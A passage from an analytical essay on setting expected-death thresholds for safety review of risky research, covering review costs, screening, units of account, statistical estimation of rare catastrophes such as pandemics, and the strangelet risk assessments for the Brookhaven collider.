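The best-known attempt to count the deaths comes from Whitney and Schneider, whose calculation Hunter sets out. They looked at ISIS-2, a large trial of clot-fighting treatments for heart attacks. It recruited patients more slowly in the United States than in Britain, which they attributed to the American requirement for fully informed consent. Their estimate was:

19,633 patients a month × 5.6% lower mortality × 8 months × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 lives

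(Whitney and Schneider give 6,538, presumably because they used unrounded figures.) Hunter converts this to 2,087 lives for a 77-day review. With r = 0.1, the break-even threshold would be nearly 21,000 expected deaths, so the 10,000-death threshold might be too low for research as valuable as ISIS-2.

Hunter thinks the method greatly exaggerates the cost. One of his objections is that researchers should get informed consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so the time it takes isn't a cost of regulation. The same is true of laboratory safety. If reviewers insist on a better air filter that the laboratory should have had anyway, the weeks spent installing it don't belong in C.

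He also points out that ISIS-2 tested treatments that worked. Delaying a trial of a useless treatment causes no deaths, and nobody knows beforehand which treatments are useless. If one project in ten were as successful as ISIS-2 and the rest saved nobody, the average number of deaths caused by a 77-day review would fall to about 209, and the break-even threshold to about 2,090.

Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly changes, and presumably neither does the number of lives it saves. This is convincing when researchers can submit their next proposal while finishing their current work, but much less so in an outbreak, when a particular piece of research is urgent and nobody could have planned it months earlier. A fast track for emergencies would prevent a lot of the harm from waiting.

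A delay also matters less if another experiment could achieve the same thing. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, cites Gryphon Scientific's finding that risky gain-of-function work was uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. Those goals might be the most important ones, so the finding doesn't show that other work could provide most of the benefit. But an applicant who claims that a delay will cause thousands of deaths should still have to explain why no safer experiment would do.

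### How often reviewers avert the harm

The threshold is as sensitive to r as it is to C. If reviewers avert the harm 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the break-even point rises from 1 expected death to 10 for the million-dollar review, and from 10,000 to 100,000 for the three-month delay. This implies that a government with incompetent reviewers should review fewer projects, although finding competent reviewers would be better.

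To avert a disaster, reviewers have to notice the danger and then get the project stopped or changed in a way that removes it. If they notice half of the dangers, get the project stopped or changed in 40% of those cases, and remove half of the risk when they do, then r, the fraction of the risk that review removes, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Nobody has good data on any of these steps. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* found that the six committees with records for 2002 rejected an average of about 4.5% of protocols. If reviewers could reduce risk only by rejecting projects, and rejected them at random, r would be 0.045 and the three-month delay would break even at about 22,000 expected deaths. But reviewers are presumably more likely to reject dangerous projects than safe ones, and they require changes to many more than they reject. At the Mozambican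 committee, more than 90% of protocols needed extra information or a correction, though many of these corrections were probably minor.

In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues asked American biosafety staff to rate how well two federal review policies reduced risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The policy on research that others could misuse scored 2.80, and the policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens scored 2.65. The staff know the system well, but their middling scores can't be converted into a probability.

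A risk review of a project that could kill millions is much more likely to be worthwhile than an ethics board review that takes the same effort, because ethics boards mostly protect the volunteers in a trial and so have few deaths to prevent. Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a book by Whitney, reports that the stricter American system of ethics boards in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade, while causing tens of thousands by blocking useful studies. Even if this is right, it is little evidence about the value of catastrophe reviews.

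The changes reviewers can request also affect r. Evans criticises a 2017 American rule that a risky pathogen experiment could go ahead only if no safer, equally effective method would "address the same question". Since changing the method usually changes the question slightly, he doubts that any experiment would fail this test. Reviewers would remove more of the danger if they could propose studying a related question of similar value using a weakened virus or a single viral protein.

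### Scarce reviewers and false alarms

If there aren't enough reviewers to review every project that deserves it, they should review the most dangerous first. Suppose that each year 1,000 projects carry more than 1 expected death, 100 carry more than 10, ten carry more than 100 and one carries more than 1,000. Reviewers who can manage ten projects a year should set the threshold at 100 expected deaths. If there were ten times as many projects at each level, they would have to raise it to 1,000.

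Reviewers seem to be scarce. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 13% of respondents said their institution had only one biosafety or biosecurity practitioner, and another 16% said it had two. University staff rated the funding for overseeing enhanced pandemic pathogens at 1.83 out of 5. Only 20% of respondents from one-person teams said their institution reviewed experiments that the misuse policy didn't cover, compared with 56% from teams of five or more. Larger teams may work at institutions that do more of this research, but people with little time may also review only what they have to.

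Still, a shortage of reviewers is a better reason to hire more of them than to set a high threshold. For a project just below the 10,000-death line, a million-dollar review with r = 0.1 saves nearly 1,000 lives, at about $1,000 each. A government that would pay $10 million to save a life should pay for that review. But experts who understand the science and have no stake in the project may take years to train, so a high threshold could make sense in the meantime.

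False alarms can also raise the threshold. Suppose that of every 100 projects rated at a given number of expected deaths, one carries that risk and the rest are harmless. The average risk is then a hundredth of the rating, so the million-dollar review breaks even at a rating of 100 instead of 1. The threshold would reach 10,000 only if just one in 10,000 alarms were real.

The estimate should already allow for the chance that a danger is imaginary, but people often treat a risk bound as though it were an estimate, and estimates of rare disasters go wrong in other ways too. The bound for the Brookhaven collider allowed up to 120 expected deaths, so a million-dollar review with r = 0.1 would have been worthwhile unless the bound overstated expected deaths by a factor of more than 120.

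The worry about false alarms is strongest when a rule covers a whole field. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* objects to a proposal to extend American review policies to all pathogens, arguing that unnecessary reviews would slow most of the country's microbiology and make it more expensive while infectious diseases continued to kill people. This is a good argument against giving every microbiologist a full review, but not against asking each of them a few questions first.

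### Screening before a full review

A two-stage system quickly screens every project and sends only the suspicious ones to a full review. The screen can use a very low threshold because it takes little effort. The full review can use a higher threshold, which reviewers apply to a better estimate of expected harm.

Suppose a funder has 1,000 projects, of which ten carry 5,000 expected deaths each and the rest carry none. Nobody knows in advance which ten are dangerous. A full review causes 100 deaths by delaying the research. It has a one-in-ten chance of averting the harm, so a review of a dangerous project saves 500 lives on average. Screening causes one death per project, and flags nine of the ten dangerous projects along with 11 harmless ones.

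| Rule | Lives lost to reviews | Lives saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every project | 100,000 | 5,000 | −95,000 |
| Full review above 10,000 expected deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, then full review if flagged | 3,000 | 4,500 | +1,500 |

The break-even formula gives a threshold of 1,000 for the full review, but the funder can't use it until someone finds the projects above it. The screen has to be reasonably good at finding them. If it flagged only five of the ten dangerous projects, with the same 11 false alarms, it would save 2,500 lives and lose 2,600.

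The Mozambican figures show how much time two-stage review can save. The local committee approved 222 protocols alone in an average of 56 days, and 40 more went on to the national committee. The average over all 262 was about 72 days, compared with 161 if every protocol had gone through both committees. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends tiered review for similar reasons, with a streamlined process for low-risk projects and an expanded assessment for high-consequence work.

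A screen that covers everybody costs money even if each form is short. COGR (2023), an association of American research institutions, surveyed 34 of them about a new data-sharing rule and projected that it would cost mid-size and large institutions more than $1 million a year each. About half of that cost was at the academic level rather than in central administration. If a safety screen cost $1 million a year at each of 100 institutions, the total would be $100 million a year, equivalent to ten lives at $10 million per life. A screen with a one-in-ten chance of averting the harm would then be worthwhile if the projects at those institutions together carried more than 100 expected deaths a year.

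Researchers who fill in their own screening forms have a reason to play down the danger, so someone else should check a sample. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) allows an independent body to audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the policy's categories.

### What to add up

Any threshold also needs a unit over which to count expected deaths. Suppose ten laboratories in a programme each run two projects a year for five years, and each project carries 600 expected deaths.

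| Unit of account | Expected deaths | Above the 10,000-death line? |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 600 | No |
| One laboratory for a year | 1,200 | No |
| One laboratory for five years | 6,000 | No |
| All ten laboratories for a year | 12,000 | Yes |
| The whole programme | 60,000 | Yes |

Small probabilities add up in the same way, even when each laboratory could truthfully call its own risk tiny. If each laboratory has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous accident each year, 50 laboratories running for ten years have about a 4.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰), assuming the accidents are independent.

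Counting by project is the easiest method to administer, because each project has an applicant, a proposal and a starting date, but it is also the easiest to evade. Researchers could avoid review by splitting a programme with 30,000 expected deaths into five projects of 6,000, each below the threshold. They might do this unintentionally, since scientists normally divide their work into separate grants and papers. A funder could add together the expected deaths from projects that share a laboratory, a pathogen and an aim. A lower threshold would help even more, because researchers would have to split the programme into more than 30,000 projects to get under a threshold of one expected death.

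Counting by year suits laboratories that run indefinitely, and makes their risks easier to compare with yearly limits in other industries. But it can make a long commitment look safer than it is. A laboratory with 8,700 expected deaths a year, like the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's example, would stay below the threshold every year but reach 87,000 expected deaths over a decade. A yearly count is reasonable if reviewers can return each year and stop the work, provided that C also covers a year of reviewing. Reviewers should count expected deaths over the laboratory's whole life if their only real chance to stop the work is before it opens.

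Counting by programme deals with splitting and accumulation, but somebody has to decide where a programme ends. A programme defined as "all research on influenza" would probably exceed almost any threshold, which wouldn't help reviewers identify the experiments to worry about. But one review can cover many similar projects. Reviewing the 100 projects in the table separately at $1 million each would cost $100 million, whereas a single review of the programme might cost a few million. Farquhar and colleagues similarly suggest that a funder could set the prices they propose once for each broad category of work. This works if the projects in a category are about equally dangerous, and a screen could pick out the exceptions.

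A project can also create risks outside its own programme. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) describes the concern that publishing gain-of-function work encourages more of it, including in countries or institutions with weaker safeguards. If an experiment carries 2,000 expected deaths and leads three less careful laboratories to run versions with 4,000 each, going ahead adds a total of 14,000 expected deaths.

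The threshold could apply to a project's total risk or only to the risk it adds. Evans argues that decisions about risk should be comparative, because a funder who turns down one experiment can usually pay for another. If a project carries 11,000 expected deaths and the likely alternative carries 3,000, its total risk is above the 10,000-death threshold, but its added risk is only 8,000.

Added risk is the right quantity for the break-even formula, since a review saves nobody if the same danger appears somewhere else. But it's a poor basis for deciding which projects need a review. Estimating it requires establishing what would happen if the project did not go ahead, which is a large part of the reviewers' job. Also, if ten laboratories want to run the same experiment, each can say that the others will do it anyway and that its own version adds almost nothing. All ten would then escape review,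 although together they might be very dangerous. A funder can avoid these problems by using total risk to decide which projects need a review, and leaving the comparison with alternatives to the reviewers.

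## Estimating rare catastrophes from little data

Whatever unit a funder uses, someone has to estimate a probability and a death toll. For car crashes, they could count past cases, but most of the disasters that would put a project above the 10,000-death threshold have never happened. Pandemics have, but the record of them is short and full of gaps.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a laboratory has run an experiment n times without a disaster. If each run has a probability p of causing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean record becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

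(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the probability of disaster is about 1%. To show that a project is below the 10,000-death line, the bound has to be below 10,000 ÷ N, which takes the following number of clean runs:

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Probability at the line | Clean runs needed |
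|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million |

If a run is one laboratory working for a year, 100 laboratories would need 24,000 years to complete the 2.4 million runs in the last row. Collecting this evidence would also be dangerous, because if the true probability of disaster were 1.25 in a million per run, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disaster along the way.

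A short clean record can therefore support very different conclusions. Suppose a type of laboratory has worked for 1,000 laboratory-years without starting a pandemic, and a pandemic would kill 10 million people. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% a year, or 30,000 expected deaths. For an estimate rather than a bound, one could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a disaster and one without. That gives 1 in 1,002, or just under 10,000 expected deaths. The same record can thus put the laboratory at three times the line or slightly below it, depending on the method. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of disaster in the first year, so when there is little data its answer comes mostly from the imaginary years.

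A clean record may overly reassure people who work with a danger every day. *Making better decisions in groups* describes evidence that we underestimate rare events when we learn about them from our own experience and overestimate them when we learn about them from others. Thirty years without a serious accident are compatible with a risk of nearly 10% a year, though a virologist with that record may feel that the risk is negligible.

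### Breaking the accident into steps

Engineers can estimate the probability of a disaster without waiting for one by drawing a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and the failures that could cause it below. The individual failures are often common enough to measure. Engineers multiply the failure probabilities if several safeguards would all have to fail, and add them if any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

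Suppose a pathogen can escape only if four safeguards fail together, and each safeguard fails in one run out of 30. The chance that all four fail is (1/30)⁴, or about 1 in 810,000. Even if an escape would kill all 8 billion people, the expected harm is about 9,900 deaths per run, just below the review threshold. By the rule of three, it takes about 90 tests without a failure to show that a safeguard fails no more than one time in 30. Testing the four safeguards separately therefore takes 360 tests, which seem to replace the 2.4 million needed to test the whole system directly.

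This multiplication only works if the safeguards fail independently. If a power cut disables all four once in every 10,000 runs, the chance of an escape is about 80 times higher than the multiplication gives, and expected deaths rise from 9,900 to 810,000. There is less than a 4% chance that any of the 360 tests would coincide with such a power cut. Even if one did, an engineer testing one safeguard might not notice that the other three had failed. Safeguards can also fail together because the same tired technician maintains them all or their designers made the same wrong assumption about how the virus spreads.

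Near misses, in which some safeguards fail but others hold, can reveal this problem. In 10,000 runs with four independent safeguards, at least two would fail in about 64 runs, and at least three in only one or two. If the laboratory's log has 20 incidents with three failures, something is causing the safeguards to fail together. A laboratory may record few near misses because it is very safe or because it punishes people who admit to them, so the log is only useful if staff report their mistakes.

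For biological laboratories, many of the inputs to a fault tree are poor. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, called for more basic research on laboratory safety after their company, Gryphon Scientific, finished its gain-of-function study. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes Gryphon's range for the chance of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident, doubles it to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American. The last step assumes that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones. Even then, the top of the resulting range is 50 times the bottom.

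### Death tolls with heavy tails

Even with a perfect estimate of a catastrophe's probability, reviewers would still have to estimate its death toll. Death tolls from outbreaks may have the fat tails that Weitzman worried about in climate change.

The Pareto distribution, or power law, is the simplest model of this. Suppose every outbreak kills at least 1,000 people and none kills more than 8 billion. The chance that an outbreak kills at least x people is then roughly (1,000 ÷ x)ᵃ, except close to the cap. The exponent a determines how quickly larger outbreaks become rarer.

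| Exponent | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Expected deaths for a project with a 1% chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2.8 million | 28,000 |

The typical outbreak is only two and a half times worse in the last row than in the first, but the average outbreak is more than 900 times worse. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, quote Weitzman's description of a race in the tail between falling probabilities and rising damages. With an exponent of 1.5, an outbreak ten times larger is about 32 times less likely, so larger outbreaks contribute less to the average. They contribute more when the exponent is 0.5, because an outbreak ten times larger is then only about three times less likely.

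At 0.5, about 65% of the average comes from outbreaks that kill more than a billion people, although only one outbreak in 1,500 is that large. A historian with a record of 72 outbreaks would have a 95% chance of finding none that large, and would probably greatly underestimate the average.

### The record of past pandemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, they rescaled the tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity. They fitted a power law to the rescaled tolls of epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, then converted the results back to the original scale. The exponent was about 0.62, and the corrected mean was 7 million.

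Only about 25 epidemics were large enough for the fit, so the exponent is very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb estimate its inverse, at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. Going two standard errors either way gives exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, a range that includes both the best and the worst rows of the table above. The result held when they randomly changed each death toll by up to 20%. That is a good test of whether errors in the old chronicles matter, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few large epidemics.

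They conclude that governments should not base their precautions on the average outcome of an epidemiological model. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, adds that an outbreak's growth rate can be well behaved even when its death toll is not. An outbreak growing 10% a week becomes about 140 times larger in a year, while one growing 20% a week becomes about 13,000 times larger. A modest error in the growth rate therefore makes a forecast of deaths useless.

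An expected-harm threshold can apply to pandemics only if averages are some guide to their harm. Cirillo and Taleb's own method does produce a finite average, because the population is finite. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) also asks how Taleb and his co-authors can justify accepting so many false alarms without tacitly judging how likely the disasters are.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, disputes that epidemic death tolls follow a power law. He finds that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics at least as well. When he ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on artificial epidemics generated from the lognormal, he could not distinguish the results from those for the real epidemics. This seems important because a lognormal always has a finite mean, while a power law with an exponent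 below 1 has an infinite mean unless something caps the death toll.

With a cap, the choice matters less than the dispute suggests. If we rule out tolls above 8 billion, Corral's lognormal has a mean of about 11.5 million deaths. His own power-law fit, with an exponent of 0.34, has a mean of about 36 million. For a project with a 0.1% chance of starting an epidemic like those in the record, the expected deaths are:

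- 7,000 with Cirillo and Taleb's corrected mean
- 11,500 with Corral's lognormal
- 36,000 with Corral's power law

The first is below the threshold and the other two are above it. But replacing the power law with a less alarming-sounding distribution does not reduce the average size of a pandemic.

Corral also shows how incomplete the record is, with only one entry between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and about one every two years since 2000. Historians were presumably more likely to miss small epidemics than large ones, which makes the average epidemic look too deadly. If they missed 72 epidemics that killed about 10,000 people each, the true average would be 2.5 million deaths instead of the recorded 4.9 million. Corral's fits changed little when he kept only the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, but that period has gaps too.

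Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger dataset of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls and durations. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found an exponent of 0.71. This isn't directly comparable with the exponents for total deaths, because a long epidemic can kill many people at a low intensity. At the rate new epidemics have started since 2000, they expect one as intense as the 1918 flu about every 400 years. At the rate around 1918, the interval was 91 years. If epidemics started three times as often as they do now, which they consider possible, it would be 127 years.

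In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues extrapolated much further and estimated that a pandemic would kill most of humanity at least once every 12,000 years on average. That rate implies over 300,000 expected deaths a year from such pandemics alone. Such a pandemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most intense epidemic in their data. A curve that fits well up to the intensity of the 1918 flu is weak evidence about pandemics so much more intense, and the main text of their journal article does not repeat the 12,000-year figure.

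All of these epidemics arose naturally, and most happened before modern medicine. A virus altered to spread more easily could be worse than the record suggests, and one that already has a vaccine could be much less dangerous. Taleb would ignore the general statistics only given a real reason to think a particular disease is different. Researchers applying for a grant will often have such a reason, and reviewers should be more willing to believe it when it makes the project look more dangerous.

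### Reporting a mean or a median

After working through all this, an assessor will probably have a wide range instead of a single figure. Suppose their central estimate for a project is 1,000 expected deaths, and they think there is about a two-thirds chance that the truth is within a factor of ten of it. If their uncertainty is lognormal, its standard deviation is one order of magnitude. The mean is then

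1,000 × e^(2.303² ÷ 2) ≈ 14,000

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten. The project is far below the line if the assessor reports the median, and above it if they report the mean.

Expected deaths are an average, so in principle the mean of the possible probabilities is the right one to use. If a disaster's probability is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in a million, the overall chance of the disaster is about one in 200. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, one in 10,000, is about 50 times too low because it gives too little weight to the worse possibility.

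But the mean depends heavily on how uncertain the assessor claims to be. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the same median of 1,000 gives a mean of 40 million. An assessor who admits to knowing very little will therefore send nearly everything to review, while an overconfident one will send very little. A funder that uses means should check whether a narrow range is justified, since researchers could otherwise avoid review by sounding sure of themselves.

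An error of one order of magnitude isn't unusual, even for natural hazards that scientists can observe. Noy and Uher report that many researchers call a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 a once-in-a-century event, which means a chance of about 10% per decade, while one group put the chance at between 0.46% and 1.88% per decade.

Errors of this size often put projects on the wrong side of the line. The table assumes that the central estimates are as likely to be too high as too low:

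| True expected deaths | Wrong side, if estimates err by one order of magnitude | Wrong side, if they err by two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 million | 2% | 16% |

So when estimates err by two orders of magnitude, nearly a third of projects with 100,000 expected deaths would escape review.

Reporting the mean instead of the central estimate would catch most of these projects. An assessor whose estimates err by one order of magnitude would multiply each central estimate by 14 to get the mean, so any project with a central estimate above about 700 would go to review. This would cut the share of projects with 100,000 expected deaths that escape review from 16% to under 2%. It would also send more than half of the projects with 1,000 expected deaths to review. Those extra reviews may be worthwhile, since a review that causes no delay can break even at as little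 as one expected death.

These percentages cover only ordinary estimation errors. They leave out the possibility of argument failure, where the theory or calculation behind an estimate is unsound.

### Asking experts

When there is too little data, assessors can ask experts. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* warns that experts tend to be overconfident. It recommends defining the question precisely, choosing people with suitable expertise and recording their reasons. It also lets experts give bounds on a probability when they can't justify a single figure. The most rigorous methods take a lot of time, so a funder would probably save them for projects near the threshold.

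One such method, the "classical model", tries to measure overconfidence. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* explains that each expert gives a median, a range that should contain the truth half the time, and a wider range that should contain it 90% of the time. The organisers can include questions whose answers they know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. The classical model preserves the differences between experts, which a reviewer needs to calculate a mean, whereas committees and Delphi surveys push participants towards agreement.

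No one can test experts in this way on one-in-a-million events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 different events a one-in-a-million chance, and none happens. By the rule of three, this shows only that such events happen less than about 0.3% of the time. The forecaster's probabilities could be 3,000 times too low without anyone finding out. *False Dichotomy Alert* defends forecasting tournaments but acknowledges that it is unclear how much their methods improve judgements about rare, high-impact events.

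The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to address this problem by asking the same people about both the near and the distant future. Its participants in 2022 were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individuals' forecasts, which did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

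That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A reviewer who always predicted no pandemic would do well for the same reason, until a pandemic occurred.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions also had almost no correlation with views on existential risk, so it gave little guidance about whose long-term forecasts to trust. Some events that participants thought very unlikely did happen. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. By contrast, Maheshwari and Goel found that crowds on the forecasting site Metaculus tend to give unlikely outcomes too high a probability. A funder therefore can't correct small probabilities by always raising or always lowering them.

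The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee said the size of a framing effect in a survey of the public had surprised the team. He expected it to matter less for experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject. The institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* reports that the organisers had to keep one sensitive biological question out of the main tournament in case discussing it spread dangerous information, and that they asked about engineered pathogens in separate surveys instead. For the most dangerous research, assessors may have to choose between debating the risks openly and keeping the details secret.

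### Recent forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked more directly about the kind of disaster that a review of pathogen research might prevent. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters on the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025.

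Turning the 0.3% into expected deaths requires an assumption about how large such epidemics would be. With a minimum of 100,000 deaths, a cap of 8 billion and an exponent of 1.5, the average epidemic would kill 300,000 people, so the expected toll would be 900 deaths a year. With an exponent of 0.5, the average epidemic would kill 28 million, and the expected toll would be 85,000 deaths a year. Asking people only for the chance of passing a minimum death toll therefore leaves out most of the information needed to apply a threshold. They should also estimate the chance of a million deaths, or a hundred million.

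Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, were able to compare some forecasts with an experiment. A randomised trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Three core tasks mattered most, and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before seeing the results, 77 people had predicted them:

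| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but there were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

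The same people disagreed far more about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the same two quartiles still differed more than 70-fold. If such an outbreak would kill 28 million people on average, estimates of 0.005% and 1% imply 1,400 and 280,000 expected deaths, so whether there is a review could depend on which expert is asked.

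Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial and saw one another's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. Both changes seem reasonable, but some forecasters may have moved towards the group's view just because others held it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is limited evidence about what novices could do with the models of 2028.

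*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, converts probabilities into expected deaths. It considers AI that lets many more science students make a virus as complex as influenza. According to the report's web page, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which equates to about 10,000 expected deaths. The report itself gives a rise from 0.15% to 1%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and reached similar medians, but all of them were very uncertain. The difference between 10,000 and 12,000 is therefore not meaningful, although a strict threshold set between them would require a review for only the higher estimate.

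These surveys also ask about the whole world over a year, while a funder has to judge one project. If 1,000 equally dangerous projects accounted for all of a 0.3% annual risk, each would have a 3-in-a-million chance of causing the epidemic, which experts probably can't judge directly. A funder could instead ask them about individual steps in the project's fault tree, such as how often an air filter fails or staff miss an infection. Some of these failures happen often enough for someone to check the experts' answers.

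## Collider experiments and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Assessors have even less evidence to use for colliders than for pathogen laboratories. No step of the feared disaster has ever happened, so they can't check how often it occurs, as they could with air filter failures or worker infections in a laboratory. Physicists have had to argue from theory and astronomy that the disaster is impossible or extremely unlikely. The best-documented case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the Brookhaven machine that Kent wrote about, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light.

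In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, small lumps of an unknown form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but Johnson describes a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

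### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so packing many up and down quarks together forces some into high-energy states. Adding a third kind of quark makes more low-energy states available. This might reduce the total energy by more than the strange quarks' extra mass increases it, in which case strange matter would be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

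A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and sit in a solid like any other atom. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe what a negatively charged one might do:

1. It attracts a nucleus, which has a positive charge, and absorbs it.
2. The larger strangelet is now positive, but it captures electrons until it is negative again.
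3. It attracts another nucleus, and the cycle repeats.
4. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it is heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it may go on growing without any help from its charge.

The Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius, possibly after an explosion like a supernova.

The Brookhaven committee thought it extremely unlikely that a collision would produce a dangerous strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions that would all have to hold. Strange matter would have to be stable without enormous pressure, even very small lumps would have to last long enough to matter, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the stable form would have to be negatively charged. Theory counts against each condition.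 Small lumps are probably unstable because of surface effects, and making a cold, dense strangelet in a hot collision has been compared to making an ice cube in a furnace.

They also tried to quantify the third condition. In a model fitted to earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about 50 times less likely to form, and each unit of strangeness makes it another five times less likely. A typical dangerous strangelet would need about 20 protons and neutrons and 22 units of strangeness, which gives one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

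Physicists had also looked for strangelets at older machines and found none. Kapusta notes that Jack Sandweiss, a member of the committee, led the search at Brookhaven's previous accelerator. That search set an upper limit of about one strangelet per billion collisions. RHIC would run 200 billion collisions, so on this evidence alone it could have made as many as 200 strangelets.

### The Moon and the supernovae

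Nobody could run enough test collisions to do better, but cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer be there. Busza and colleagues turn this into a bound as follows:

1. About 10²⁸ iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator.
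2. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast and would probably break up in the lunar soil. Allowing for this divides the number of useful collisions by a million, leaving 10²².
3. The Moon has survived, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10²².
4. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the chance is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

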